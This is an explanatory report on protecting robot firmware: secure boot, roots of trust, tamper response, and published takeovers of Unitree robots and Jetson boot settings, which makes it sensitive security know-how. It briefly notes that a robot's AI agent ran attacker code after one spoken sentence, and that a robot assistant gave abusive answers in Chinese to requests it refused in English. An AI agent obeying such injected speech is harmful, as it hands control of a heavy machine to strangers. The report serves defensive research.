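# Hardware roots of trust and self-destruct mechanisms as protection against tampering with robot firmware

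## How robot firmware can be replaced, and what hardware can do about it

Firmware is the software stored in a device that starts it and controls its hardware. In a robot, the main processor, the small controllers in the joints, many of the sensors and the circuit that cuts the power in an emergency each have their own firmware. Reflashing means overwriting the stored firmware with another version, authorised or not. A reflashed robot may move differently, exceed a speed limit or send its camera pictures to a stranger, and the change survives a restart.

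Hardware can make robot firmware harder to replace. A chip can block software that lacks the maker's signature, keep secret keys where the rest of the machine cannot read them, or report to a remote computer which software it has started. Some chips erase their keys or destroy themselves when a sensor detects an intrusion. Engineers developed most of these defences for personal computers, bank equipment and data centres, and robots have some of them because they use the same chips.

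The simplest protection would be firmware that nobody can change. Many devices work that way, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), but robot makers mostly allow firmware updates. The Chinese manufacturer Unitree, for example, advertises continuous wireless upgrades for its G1 humanoid, as Mayoral-Vilches notes in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025). Since firmware in such a machine must be replaceable, the defence has to distinguish authorised replacements from all others.

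### The computers in a robot

According to AgiBot's *On-board Computer*, a page of developer documentation, the company's X2 Ultra humanoid has three main computers, one for motion control, one for interaction with people, and one for customers' own software. The customers' computer is an NVIDIA Jetson Orin NX, a module with a graphics processor for AI work. AgiBot prohibits customers from building or running their own code on the motion computer, citing safety. That prohibition only works on customers who read the manual, so stopping anyone else requires a technical check.

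A robot's main AI computer handles vision, speech and planning. Its firmware starts the chip and then loads an operating system, usually a version of Linux. The motion controller turns a plan into coordinated movement and keeps a legged robot upright. In *SoK*, a review of humanoid security, Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025) point out that the control loops for walking and grasping often repeat in less than 10 milliseconds. A security check that runs during movement has to fit into that time, which is one reason so much of the protection happens at start-up.

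Below the motion controller, small processors called microcontrollers drive the individual motors. The prototype in *Development of a Humanoid Robot Prototype for Multimodal Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), for example, uses microcontrollers for the motors and a Jetson for perception and planning. The firmware at each joint ultimately controls how much current reaches the motor. In *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in robots that run on AI, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain that an attacker who controls this level can override the planner's commands and disable the limits on speed and torque. Collision avoidance at higher levels then offers no protection.

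A safety controller monitors the emergency stop and the configured limits, and removes power when something is wrong. Feng and colleagues want stopping functions that still work after an attacker has taken over the main controller. That independence is harder to keep when the safety controller needs an update. ABB's *Firmware, boot code and boot project update*, part of the manual for a general industrial safety controller, describes loading new safety firmware through the non-safety processor or from a memory card. ABB requires a complete safety validation of the application after each such update.

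A single update may reach several of these computers. To update the industrial arms covered by Universal Robots' *Service Handbook UR Series* (2026), a technician inserts a USB stick, and the installer rewrites the firmware of the control box and the teach pendant, the hand-held screen used to program the arm. Any new joint firmware is installed when the technician switches the arm on.

### The ways in

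A **wireless update** requires no physical contact with the robot, which downloads a new image (a complete copy of the software) and writes it into its own memory. An attacker who controls the update server, or finds a flaw in the program that receives the image, may be able to compromise a whole fleet at once. Surve and colleagues also describe attacks on the manufacturer's build system, in which the intruder inserts code before release or steals the signing keys, so that the malicious version goes out as a normal update.

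**A debug port** is a set of contacts on the circuit board that engineers use to halt a processor and read or change its memory. Factories need these ports for programming and fault-finding. If the maker leaves one open, anyone who can reach the board has nearly the same control over the processor. According to Feng and colleagues, the maker can disable the port permanently, lock it when the product leaves the factory, or require proof of authorisation before it opens.

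**Recovery mode** lets a chip accept fresh firmware over a cable even when the stored copy is damaged. People normally use it for legitimate purposes. Universal Robots explains how to make a bootable drive for a control box whose internal storage has failed, and NVIDIA's *Reference Documentation* for one of its robot-control projects includes a guide to reflashing the Jetson inside a Unitree G1. Without recovery mode, some failed updates would leave the hardware permanently unusable.

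**Removing the memory chip** lets someone replace the firmware without going through the processor. Many designs keep the firmware in a separate chip, which a person with soldering equipment can take off, rewrite and put back. Sometimes no soldering is needed. Universal Robots keeps its control box software on an SD card behind a cabinet door, and its list of recommended service tools includes the cabinet key and a card reader.

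**Replacing a whole board** bypasses the original computer's defences, because that computer is no longer in the robot. The remaining parts would have to detect the substitute. Universal Robots' arms release their brakes only if the robot type stored in the arm matches the type configured in the control box. This check catches a technician's mistake, but a substitute box of the right type passes it. To detect such a substitute, the parts would need cryptographic identities that they prove to each other, and every independent repair shop would then need a way to enrol spare parts.

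Fault injection can help an attacker use these routes, although it doesn't write firmware itself. The attacker disturbs a chip's voltage, clock or surroundings at a chosen moment so that the chip skips or miscalculates a step. If the chip skips the firmware check, it may run an image that arrived by any of the five routes.

### Who might try

Surve and colleagues observe that humanoids work in hospitals, factories and public places, where people can walk up to them, touch the casing and look for a port. This makes physical attacks possible for people who would never get into a locked data centre to attack a server.

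A remote attacker has no physical access but can try the same method on thousands of machines. A thief has one machine, as much time as the job takes, and little to lose if it breaks. The thief usually wants to resell the machine or get the data inside. Robots need different protection against each attacker. A signature check on updates does a lot against the remote attacker, but the thief can open the case and work on the chips directly.

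Repairers need much the same access as thieves, because their work involves opening cases, swapping boards and reloading firmware. Universal Robots states that unauthorised repair voids the warranty, which is a contractual barrier. A locked debug port is a technical barrier that stops repairers as well as thieves.

Makers may regard an owner who installs other software as an attacker. Some owners do want to remove a safety limit, but others have better reasons. Mayoral-Vilches found that the G1 sent detailed data about its state and surroundings to outside servers without the user's explicit consent, and an owner who objects to that might reasonably want different firmware. The same circuit can protect the maker's control of a robot or protect the person who bought it, depending on which key it holds.

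A dishonest or compromised supplier can act before the robot is built, by altering firmware that has not yet been signed or adding hidden logic to the chip design. A state may be able to do any of the above, and may also have a laboratory and the legal power to intercept a shipment or order a company to sign firmware. States are also defenders, since an enemy may capture their drones.

### How a device recognises the right firmware

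The basic tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length. Suppose the firmware of a joint consists of four bytes, 12, 7, 30 and 5, and the third byte is the speed limit in degrees per second. A toy hash function multiplies each byte by its position, adds the results and keeps the last two digits. The sum is 12 + 14 + 90 + 20 = 136, so the hash is 36. If someone raises the speed limit from 30 to 90, the sum becomes 316 and the hash becomes 16, so a controller set to start only when the hash is 36 will not start.

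The attacker can easily defeat this toy hash by also changing the last byte from 5 to 10, which makes the sum 336 and the hash 36 again. SHA-256, a real hash function, produces a 256-bit hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash.

Even with a good hash, an attacker who can rewrite the file may also be able to rewrite the expected hash stored beside it. A digital signature lets the device detect this. The maker computes the signature from the hash using a private key that never leaves its premises. The device holds the matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot produce them. ISO (2025), in its standard 19790 for cryptographic modules, defines a digital signature as data that let the recipient prove where something came from and that it is intact. In the toy example, the attacker can store the new hash next to the altered file but cannot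 sign it.

The attacker's remaining option is to replace the public key too. All the checks depend on some hardware, code and key material that the device does not check, called the root of trust. NIST's glossary entry for *roots of trust* includes the definition "a starting point that is implicitly trusted." On a typical chip, the root consists of the boot ROM and a public key. The boot ROM is the first code the chip runs, and the factory fixes it permanently. The key is stored in that ROM or in one-time fuses, which are bits that the maker can set once and never reset. The boot ROM checks the next program, that program checks the one after it, and so on up to the operating system, in a sequence called a chain of trust.

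When a root of trust is fixed in boot ROM, any flaw in it stays in every chip already sold, while a flaw in later firmware can be corrected with an update. *Mjolnir* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to search three open-source root-of-trust projects for flaws, including one that ships in Chromebook laptops. The projects' maintainers confirmed 64 of the findings as security-relevant bugs that they had not known about. That count includes places where the code merely lacks a required extra safeguard, and confirmation did not require demonstrating an attack on a finished product.

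The chain can leave parts of a robot unchecked. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), a study of malicious software in lidar (the laser sensors robots use to measure distance), lists three gaps. Sensors may lack the signature checks that protect the main computer. A supplier who tampers with the image before signing gets a valid signature. And signatures usually cover the main firmware image but not calibration tables and settings, which also affect the sensor's output. Feng and colleagues add that the AI model normally loads after start-up has finished, so it needs its own check. According to TechTarget's *How can platform firmware be protected from attacks*, a machine with parts from several makers may need several independent roots of trust.

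An old firmware version still carries a valid signature after someone finds a vulnerability in it, so a signature check alone does not block it. Rollback protection makes the device refuse to install or run such a version, though legitimate users sometimes need to return to an earlier one. Universal Robots advises against downgrading because it can break compatibility with the hardware, but for users of its PolyScope 5 software who must downgrade, it recommends restoring a system backup.

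### Refusing and reporting

In secure boot, each start-up stage checks the signature of the next and runs it only if the check passes. This happens inside the robot and needs no network. In measured boot, each stage hashes the next, records the result and lets it run. Attestation uses this record: the device signs a statement about its software, and a remote party compares the statement with a list of approved versions. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) also distinguishes between checks that a machine enforces on itself and evidence that it provides to outsiders.

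MacDonald and colleagues describe a design that ties the record to the device's keys. The chip combines a built-in secret with the hash of each stage to derive the keys for later use. Altered firmware therefore receives different keys and cannot sign a statement with the genuine version's keys.

Secure boot can keep a robot with bad firmware from starting, whereas measured boot lets it start and move. Secure boot will also block a robot whose owner installed a faulty update, and without a working recovery route that robot is bricked, or permanently unusable. In its firmware guidelines, NIST recommends recovery as well as protection and detection. With measured boot, a hospital or warehouse may exclude the altered robot from its network, which penalizes a robot that works in a fleet but doesn't affect a stolen one in a garage. Neither method detects an attacker who waits until approved software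 is running and then exploits a flaw in it.

Attestation may also prove less than the word suggests. *Practical Zero-Trust for Mission-Critical Robotic Fleets via Hardware Attestation* (2026) describes a small wheeled robot, a TurtleBot3, fitted with a security chip that proved the robot's identity before it joined the fleet. This step added a negligible 314 milliseconds to start-up. But Feng and colleagues stress that proving a robot's identity is separate from verifying its software, so a correctly identified robot can still be running the wrong program.

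### Keeping secrets in a machine that others can open

All of this depends on keys. Attackers seldom try to break the encryption itself; according to the Trusted Computing Group's *What is a Root-of-Trust (RoT)?*, they manipulate the device into revealing its keys. A secure enclave is a part of a processor, or a separate chip, that keeps keys and code out of reach of the main operating system. The robot's Linux system can request a signature from the enclave but cannot read the key. A Trusted Platform Module, or TPM, is a standardised security component, often a separate chip, that stores keys and boot measurements and signs reports about them. The TurtleBot3 had one. A TPM can report bad firmware, but the processor will still run it unless some other mechanism stops it.

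Three further terms apply when someone attacks the hardware itself. Tamper resistance makes intrusion difficult, for example with a hard coating over the chip. Tamper evidence means that interference leaves a trace an inspector can find, such as a broken seal. Tamper response is an automatic reaction, which may be a reset, the erasure of secret keys (zeroization) or physical destruction.

The US standard for cryptographic modules, FIPS 140-3, groups such measures into four levels. According to a summary by atsec (2019), a company that tests products against the standard, level 1 requires only production-grade components, and level 2 requires tamper evidence and an opaque covering. Level 3 requires the module to detect and respond to the opening of covers and doors. Level 4 requires detection that completely surrounds the module, as well as a design that counters fault injection. A certificate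 covers only the module, which in a robot might be one chip on one board, and not the joints or sensors.

The upper levels are difficult to apply to robots. Universal Robots asks its customers to open the control box during inspections, check the terminals and vacuum out the dust. A circuit that erased the keys whenever the door opened would erase them during routine maintenance unless the technician had an authorised way to switch it off, and that procedure would need protection too.

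### Four questions for any mechanism

A signature check and a chip that destroys itself have little in common as engineering. Four questions make them comparable.

1. What does the mechanism protect? It may be the firmware, a key, the robot's identity or the data in its memory, and it may cover one computer out of a dozen.
2. Against whom? Protection that defeats a remote attacker may do nothing about a thief with a soldering iron or a supplier with a signing key.
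3. What did breaking it take? The useful answer gives the access, equipment, money and time that a real attack needed, and whether the maker could repair the flaw afterwards. Where nobody has published an attack, that may only mean that nobody competent has tried.
4. What does it cost honest users? The price of the chip is often the smallest part. Owners also pay in failed updates, repairs that only the maker can carry out, and machines that lock or erase themselves by mistake.

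## Unitree's humanoids and robot dogs: attacks on commercial robots

Unitree, a company in Hangzhou, China, makes the G1 and H1 humanoids and the Go2 and B2 robot dogs. Researchers can afford to buy these robots and take them apart, and between September 2025 and August 2026 several teams published ways to take control of them. Some of the attacks give complete control from within Bluetooth range. Most of the attacks don't change Unitree's firmware, so a signature check at start-up would not detect them.

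An attacker who takes over a robot's software makes a running program do something its developers did not intend. On a Linux computer, the attacker usually wants root access, the administrator's power to read, change and run anything. A takeover by itself affects only the working memory, so it ends when the robot restarts, whereas replaced firmware runs again at every start. However, an attacker with root access can usually write to the storage too, and so replace the firmware. Secure boot can catch replaced firmware, but it does nothing about a takeover until the next restart.

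### The G1's boot and storage protections

Mayoral-Vilches, who founded the robot security company Alias Robotics, took a G1 apart. The main circuit board is behind the chest cover and carries a Rockchip RK3588 processor and a separate flash memory chip for the firmware and files. The board has no hardware security module (a dedicated component for guarding keys), and several important chips lack tamper-evident packaging, so someone who tampered with the board might leave no trace on those chips.

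Mayoral-Vilches does not say whether Unitree had enabled secure boot on this particular robot. Writing about its RK3588 processor, Mayoral-Vilches warns that little public documentation exists for secure boot, mentions gaps in the chain of trust that reverse engineering had exposed, and recommends enabling the full chain. The method of first access was withheld for safety reasons, so readers cannot tell whether the attack had to get past a start-up check.

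Unitree encrypts the G1's configuration files in two layers. The outer layer uses one key for every G1, and Mayoral-Vilches recovered it in less than 0.02 seconds. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), a shorter paper on the same robot, confirms that several G1s shared the key, so breaking one robot exposes the outer layer on all of them. The inner layer depends on details of each robot, apparently including its processor's serial number and its network address. Mayoral-Vilches could not fully reverse this layer, which is a success for Unitree. But serial numbers and network addresses are not secret. The attacker lacks only the formula that combines them, and someone may eventually extract it from the software. A secure enclave would instead derive the key from a secret that the software cannot read.

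This kind of encryption hides the settings but doesn't prove who wrote them. It also stops owners from changing which servers the robot sends its data to, so it protects both the robot and Unitree's access to it.

As further software defences, the G1 generates new passwords at every start, and its main control program resists attempts to observe it while it runs. However, the robot does not attest its running services. Mayoral-Vilches also found a private key for Unitree's cloud service in a file that any program on the robot could read. A security chip prevents this kind of exposure.

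### Replacing the firmware

The clearest evidence about secure boot comes from the Go2. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports ten flaws in the robot's radio links, phone app, cloud service and circuit board. One flaw, in the recovery mode of the Rockchip processor, let the researchers copy the entire flash memory with a USB cable and a publicly available program. The robot required no password and did not enforce secure boot. The same mode also allows writing to the flash memory, so an attacker with a few minutes at the port could install altered firmware that survives every restart, and the owner would have no reliable way to notice.

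Huang and colleagues demonstrated the copying and describe the writing as possible, but other people have written firmware to a Go2. In *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells*, the security researcher Olivier Laflamme (2026) recounts buying one with a colleague in October 2025 and installing firmware version 1.1.7 on it with a recovery script from a community of Unitree owners. They chose that version because a known attack worked on it, although Unitree had already reached version 1.1.11. Rollback protection would have blocked the older version if the robot had ever run the newer one.

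These findings do not settle the question for the G1. According to the US National Vulnerability Database entry *CVE-2025-35027*, all Unitree models use firmware derived from the same code. But secure boot also depends on settings that the maker fixes in each chip, and these may differ in Unitree's humanoids. Huang and colleagues report no fix for the Go2. They recommend signature checks at start-up, authentication before anyone can write firmware, restricted debug ports and rollback protection.

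Attackers can also reach the firmware through Unitree's own update packages. *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) describes a flaw that Andreas Makris, an independent researcher, found in them. The group Austin Hackers Anonymous (AHA!) published the entry in CVE, the international catalogue of software flaws. Unitree uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt its packages. Every robot needs this key to open an update, and Makris found the key material in the robot's update program. Anyone who has the key can make a package that the robot cannot distinguish from Unitree's. With digital signatures, the robot would hold only the public key, which can be used to check a signature but not to create one.

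A forged package can replace the robot's whole operating system, and AHA! warns that this could install a backdoor that survives later updates. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), the flaw appeared to affect every product Unitree was selling on 26 February 2026. An attacker still has to get the package onto the robot, and at that date nobody had publicly documented a way to do so without the owner's knowledge. AHA! published the flaw without first telling Unitree, citing the company's past hostility to such reports, and suggested signed updates as the fix. Robots already in use would have to receive the first update that checks signatures as a package in the old format.

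Some owners of Unitree robots alter the software themselves. Unitree disables certain advanced movements on cheaper models such as the G1 AIR. *Skynet Starter Kit*, a talk by Qu, Xu and Xiao at the Chaos Communication Congress, describes how they decoded the protected programs that impose these limits and changed them to unlock the movements.

### UniPwn

During set-up, Unitree's robots receive the name and password of the owner's Wi-Fi network over Bluetooth. In September 2025 Makris, Kevin Finisterre and Konstantin Severov published UniPwn, an attack on this function in the Go2, B2, G1 and H1. All the robots used the same built-in encryption keys, which Makris had made public in July. According to AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), the set-up program also passed the network details to the operating system without checking whether they contained commands. Anyone within Bluetooth range could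 therefore run commands as root.

The published demonstration only restarted the robot. Makris told the magazine IEEE Spectrum that an attacker could instead hide malicious code in the start-up routine, so that control survives a restart, and block new firmware (*Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, 2025). The researchers also warned that an infected robot could search for others nearby and infect them. Both were plausible extensions of UniPwn that the researchers had not shown publicly. Police in Nottinghamshire, England, were testing a Go2 at the time, and Makris says they did not respond to a warning.

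Unitree was slow to repair the flaw. The researchers first contacted the company in May 2025, and in July it indicated that a fix might take years. On 29 September, after publication, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. On 7 October, AHA! confirmed that recent updates had not removed the vulnerability.

### Two flaws in the Go2's programming feature

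Go2 owners can write small programs for the robot in the phone app and assign each to a button on the hand-held controller. Laflamme and the same colleague found two ways to misuse this feature and published them in February 2026.

Exploiting the first flaw required access to the robot's network but no password. The robot's internal messaging system did not check who sent a message, so an outsider could submit a program and attach it to a button. Exploiting the second required access to the owner's Android phone, where the app kept the programs in an unprotected database. According to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-27510*, a Croatian record of this flaw, the robot ran whatever program the app sent without checking its integrity. In both cases, the malicious program ran as root when the owner pressed the button.

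The attacker's program also remained on the robot after a restart. *CVE-2026-27509* (2026), a record from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, confirms this for the first flaw. The attacker did not need to change the firmware, because the robot stored the malicious program with the owner's own programs. A signature check on Unitree's software would therefore have passed at every start.

Unitree handled these reports better than it had handled UniPwn. It opened an official channel for security reports in November 2025, and Laflamme praises its staff as prompt and professional. Version 1.1.13, released on 24 February 2026, addressed the phone flaw. The network attack had already stopped working on the ordinary model with version 1.1.11, where Unitree had closed off the relevant messages. Unitree will probably leave the network flaw open on the EDU model, which it sells for research and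 education, because researchers buy that model to send it their own commands.

### UniBLEed

On 27 August 2026 Laflamme published two more attacks, this time on the G1 EDU, under the name UniBLEed. Both gave root access to the computer that controls the robot's movement.

One attack required a network connection to the robot but no password. The chatbot service accepted uploaded files without properly checking where it would save them, so an attacker could place a program in a folder that another service trusted.

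The other attack worked from Bluetooth range. By then the G1 EDU had its own encryption key, an improvement on the shared key behind UniPwn. Paganini (2026) explains in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* that the robot would give a nearby device an encrypted copy of this key, which only Unitree's cloud service could decrypt. The service decrypted it for anyone with a free Unitree account, without checking whether they owned the robot. With the key, Laflamme could reach the Wi-Fi set-up functions, where a memory error in the Bluetooth program led to root access. The set-up script also inserted the Wi-Fi password into a file without sanitizing it, a mistake similar to the one that made UniPwn possible.

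According to Laflamme, an attacker with this access could spy through the robot's cameras and microphones, tamper with its movement or disable collision detection. The G1 weighs about 90 pounds (41 kg), so disabling collision detection could lead to someone being injured. A compromised G1 could also attack another G1. Novel Bits' *A "wormable" Bluetooth attack on humanoid robots* (2026) describes the attack as spreading indefinitely, but Laflamme tested it on only two robots in one room. Neither Paganini nor The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) says whether the attacker kept control after a restart.

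Unitree added the missing ownership check to its cloud service by 6 August 2026 and paid Laflamme $5,000. The check blocked the published Bluetooth attack on other people's robots but did not fix the memory error, which an attacker who already had a robot's key could still exploit. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) lists G1 EDU firmware up to version 1.5.2 as vulnerable, and The Hacker News could not confirm a version that fixes either flaw.

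### Attacks through the cloud, the phone and speech

Qu and colleagues had shown earlier that an attacker does not need to be near the robot. A flaw in Unitree's cloud management service let them take over any G1 connected to the internet. They also gained root access with a single spoken or written sentence that made the robot's AI agent run their code. They do not say in their summary of the talk whether this control survived a restart or whether Unitree has fixed the flaws.

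The nine other flaws that Huang and colleagues found in the Go2 are also outside the firmware. Three concern Bluetooth set-up, where a shared key and a predictable greeting let someone nearby impersonate the app and obtain the owner's Wi-Fi password. The app accepts any security certificate, so an attacker on the network can intercept its connection to the cloud. Other apps on the owner's phone can send the robot forged movement commands. The robot's remote login has a default password, which gives anyone on the same network full control unless the owner has changed it. The AI assistant gave abusive answers in Chinese to requests that it refused in English.

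The remaining two flaws concern ownership. An attacker can register an unclaimed robot to a different account, or cancel the rightful owner's registration and then claim the robot. The registration is in Unitree's cloud, so restarting the robot does not undo the theft. Huang and colleagues trace both flaws to the lack of a secret unique to each robot. If a security chip held such a secret, the cloud service could require the robot itself to prove it was taking part in the registration. The researchers report no fixes for any of the nine flaws.

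### What secure boot would have changed

If Unitree had used strict secure boot, all these robots would have checked the operating system and Unitree's own programs as well as the first start-up code, but not settings or owners' programs, which have to remain changeable. These checks would have stopped some of the attacks and ended others at the next restart. The rest would still have worked, because in those attacks genuine software carried out a malicious command.

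| Attack | Access needed | Control after a restart | Effect of secure boot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered firmware on the Go2 | USB port | Survives | Stops it |
| Forged update package | A way to install an update | Survives | Stops it |
| Unlocked movements on the G1 AIR | Own robot | Not stated | Stops it |
| UniPwn | Bluetooth range | Possible, not shown | Ends it at restart |
| Factory login password on the Go2 | Same network | Possible, not shown | Ends it at restart |
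| UniBLEed, both attacks | Network or Bluetooth range | Not stated | Ends it at restart |
| G1 takeover through the cloud or AI agent | Internet, or speech and text | Not stated | Ends it at restart |
| Go2 programming feature, both flaws | Same network, or owner's phone | Survives | None |
| Eight other Go2 flaws | Bluetooth, network, phone app, cloud or speech | Ownership changes survive | None |

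Secure boot would have stopped one of the ten flaws that Huang and colleagues describe and limited another. The table omits the G1 analysis by Mayoral-Vilches because the method of access is secret.

The attacks in the first three rows all change Unitree's own software. Secure boot would have kept the altered software from running, although an attacker could still disable the robot by installing a bad package. Secure boot would not have stopped Huang and colleagues from reading the Go2's memory. Preventing that requires encrypted storage.

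Ending an attack at restart offers limited protection. The attacker has full control until then, and a walking robot can hurt someone in seconds. The flaw also remains after the restart, so another infected robot within Bluetooth range could attack again. Secure boot may not end the attack even then, because many designs check the code that starts the machine and the core of the operating system, but not every file. The malicious start-up routine that Makris described could survive under such a design.

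The flaws in the last two rows have to be fixed in the software that accepted the command. The messaging system needed to authenticate senders, the robot needed to check programs from the phone, and the cloud service needed proof of ownership. Hardware can help prove ownership by holding the robot's secret, but not if a server gives that secret away. UniBLEed showed that each G1 EDU had its own key and that Unitree's server gave it to strangers.

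Secure boot would also have restricted owners by blocking the unlocked movements on the G1 AIR, and probably the community tools Laflamme used to find flaws that Unitree then repaired. Mayoral-Vilches advised owners to put their robots on an isolated Wi-Fi network and turn off Bluetooth, and told IEEE Spectrum, "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real." With a strict chain of trust under Unitree's key, owners could hack their robots to secure them only where Unitree allowed it.

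### How typical Unitree is

The number of published flaws is weak evidence that Unitree's security is worse than its competitors'. Mayoral-Vilches explains that researchers concentrate on the company because its robots are available and affordable. Unitree said in August 2026 that it had produced about 18,000 humanoids, according to Humanoid.guide's *Unitree humanoid claims 12.66 m/s sprint and 2 meter jump*. Outsiders have much less opportunity to find flaws in a rival's robots if those robots never leave a few partner factories.

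Surve and colleagues tried to compare humanoids systematically. They screened 530 papers, kept 89, and identified 39 kinds of attack and 35 defences, which they sorted into seven layers from the physical hardware to conversation with people. They calculate each attack's severity by multiplying its likelihood by its impact, both rated between 0 and 1. For example, an attack with a likelihood of 0.5 and an impact of 0.8, the value for danger to people or property, has a severity of 0.4. An attack that cannot apply to a particular robot has a severity of 0 for that robot. The researchers then estimate how well the robot's defences work against each attack, combine the results into a percentage, and test the scoring with randomly varied inputs.

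Surve and colleagues applied their framework to three humanoids: SoftBank's Pepper, the Unitree G1 EDU and Agility Robotics' Digit. Their security maturity scores ranged from 39.9% to 79.5%. This suggests that security varies considerably between humanoids, but three robots are too few to establish what is normal. The framework's likelihood estimates also rest partly on expert judgement. No major attack on a humanoid was publicly known when Surve and colleagues wrote. Soon afterwards, IEEE Spectrum described UniPwn as the first major public attack on a commercial humanoid. Mayoral-Vilches objects that such frameworks organise knowledge that barely exists yet, and considers hands-on analysis of real robots more informative.

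But the hands-on analysis also has weaknesses as a comparison. Mayoral-Vilches calls the G1's security architecture probably the most elaborate in any commercial robot and rates it above an unspecified "industry average" in every category. That includes the absence of built-in secrets, even though the analysis recovered a built-in key that every G1 shares. The overall grade is B+ in one chapter and B in another.

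The survey's individual cases are better evidence that Unitree's problems are common. Researchers found that Pepper sent camera pictures and sound without encryption and let outsiders control it without a password. Another team found 86 vulnerabilities in Universal Robots controllers. Researchers were also able to install malicious firmware on the hand-held control screen of an ABB industrial robot because the robot did not check for a signature. The firmware survived restarts and could mislead the operator about what the robot was doing.

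Surve and colleagues generalise from the ABB case, which involves an industrial arm, to say that humanoids mostly use unsigned firmware and weak update channels. Unitree's update packages fit that description. To support secure boot as a defence, they cite components, namely NVIDIA's Jetson modules and a type of programmable chip, but name no humanoid whose maker has enabled it.

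## NVIDIA Jetson: how signed boot works on a robot's main computer

A Jetson module can check its start-up code from the first bootloader to the operating system kernel, but the robot maker has to turn on most of these checks. A Jetson inside a robot is therefore only weak evidence that the robot has secure boot enabled.

NVIDIA supports two current families of Jetson, Orin and the newer Thor. AgiBot's X2 Ultra has an Orin. Both run Jetson Linux, a version of Ubuntu. NVIDIA lists Jetson Linux 39.2.2 as the current release.

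### From power-on to the operating system

When the power comes on, the processor runs its boot ROM. According to NVIDIA's *Secure Boot*, this code checks the signature on the bootloader, the software that prepares the machine for the operating system. The robot maker holds the private key that produces the signature.

An Orin chip has few fuses, so it does not store the whole public key. NVIDIA's *Fuse Configuration File* explains that the maker burns a 512-bit hash of the key into the fuses instead. The key arrives with the firmware. The boot ROM hashes it, compares the result with the hash in the fuses, and uses the key to check the signature only if the two match.

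Thor accepts up to 16 keys in the same fuse space. The maker hashes each public key, then hashes the list of hashes and burns the result into the fuses. Changing any key would change that result.

The bootloader is a series of programs. The early ones, MB1 and MB2, set up the chip, and MB2 then loads UEFI, standard start-up software that personal computers also use. The key in the fuses protects everything up to and including UEFI, which then checks the next files with a separate set of keys.

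NVIDIA's *UEFI Secure Boot* describes these keys as a hierarchy. A platform key at the top authorises a key exchange key, which authorises changes to a database of accepted signing keys. A second database lists forbidden keys and hashes. UEFI uses the databases to check the operating system's loader, the kernel (the core of Linux), and a small temporary file system that prepares the main disk. It also checks the loader's settings and the device tree, a file that describes the hardware to the kernel. If the maker has enabled it, the kernel can then check the signatures of its add-on modules.

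If a maker turns on the UEFI checks without the boot ROM check, nothing verifies UEFI itself, and an attacker who can write to the memory chip could install a UEFI that accepts everything. NVIDIA therefore strongly recommends enabling both.

The maker can enable the UEFI checks while installing the software or later, from the running Linux system. If the maker enables them later, an administrator can turn them off through a menu. If the maker enables them during installation, only another installation can remove them. NVIDIA recommends enabling them during installation for finished products.

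### Encrypted storage

Disk encryption protects against the kind of memory copying that Huang and colleagues demonstrated on the Go2. Jetson Linux offers it as an option.

The bootloader cannot read encrypted files, so NVIDIA's *Partition Layout* divides the disk in two. A small unencrypted partition holds the kernel and the other start-up files, which rely on their signatures for protection. The encrypted partition holds the rest of the file system, normally including the robot maker's programs and any AI models.

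A robot has to unlock its disk without anyone typing a password. NVIDIA's *Disk Encryption Concepts* describes how software in a protected part of the processor derives the passphrase:

1. It combines a stored encryption key with the chip's identification number, which gives a key unique to that module.
2. It combines the result with the disk's own identifier to produce the passphrase.
3. A program in the temporary file system requests the passphrase and unlocks the disk.
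4. The same program tells the protected software to refuse further requests until the next restart.

The last step prevents malicious software that gets in later from requesting the passphrase again. Someone who removes the disk and connects it to another computer gets only scrambled data. Unlike the encryption of the G1's settings, this protection depends on a hardware secret, because the stored encryption key is encrypted with a key in the fuses.

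A thief who takes the whole robot has an easier task, because the robot unlocks its own disk each time it starts. The thief still needs a login or a flaw in a running program, but NVIDIA acknowledges that disk encryption does not protect against either.

Disk encryption also depends on signed boot. The program that receives the passphrase is on the unencrypted partition, so without a signature check an attacker could replace it with a version that records the passphrase.

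### What the maker has to enable

NVIDIA cannot activate the first signature check in advance, because the fuses must hold the robot maker's key. Developers also need modules that run unsigned software while they build a robot. The protections on an Orin start out as follows.

| Protection | New module | What the maker must do |
|---|---|---|
| Signature check on the bootloader | Off | Burn a key hash and security settings into the fuses |
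| Encryption of the bootloader | Off | Burn a second, secret key and encrypt the software with it |
| Signature check on the kernel and start-up files | Off | Create UEFI keys and sign the files |
| Signature check on kernel modules | Optional | Enable it in the kernel and sign the modules |
| Version check on bootloader components | On, with every minimum version at 0 | Raise the minimum versions |
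| Fuse counter against old versions | Does not advance | Burn an opt-in fuse |
| Disk encryption | Off | Replace the sample key and install an encrypted disk |

The version check is the only check that works without the maker's intervention. It compares version numbers in unauthenticated files, so an attacker who can rewrite the storage can also rewrite the numbers. With minimum versions of 0, it would reject nothing even without tampering.

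NVIDIA's *Disk Encryption* requires the maker to set an option when installing the software. A maker who follows only the basic installation instructions will therefore ship a robot that works normally but has an unencrypted disk and doesn't enforce signatures.

### When a fuse is wrong

Once a fuse bit is set to 1, nobody can reset it to 0. In NVIDIA's example, a fuse with the value 1 (binary 001) can therefore become 3 (011) or 5 (101), which both keep the last bit set. It cannot become 4 (100), because the chip would have to reset that bit.

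NVIDIA's tool burns the fuses in the order the maker lists them. It does not check whether one value depends on another, and NVIDIA warns that the wrong order may leave the module inoperable. The SecurityMode fuse blocks most further changes. If the maker burns it after an incorrect key hash, the module will reject everything the maker signs. Reinstalling the software cannot fix this, so someone has to replace the module.

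In *Secure Boot Fusing Issue on Jetson Orin Nano*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, a developer suspects that the fusing tool burned zeros instead of the supplied keys. The developer had created a 2048-bit RSA key, which Orin no longer supports, but it is unclear whether this caused the problem.

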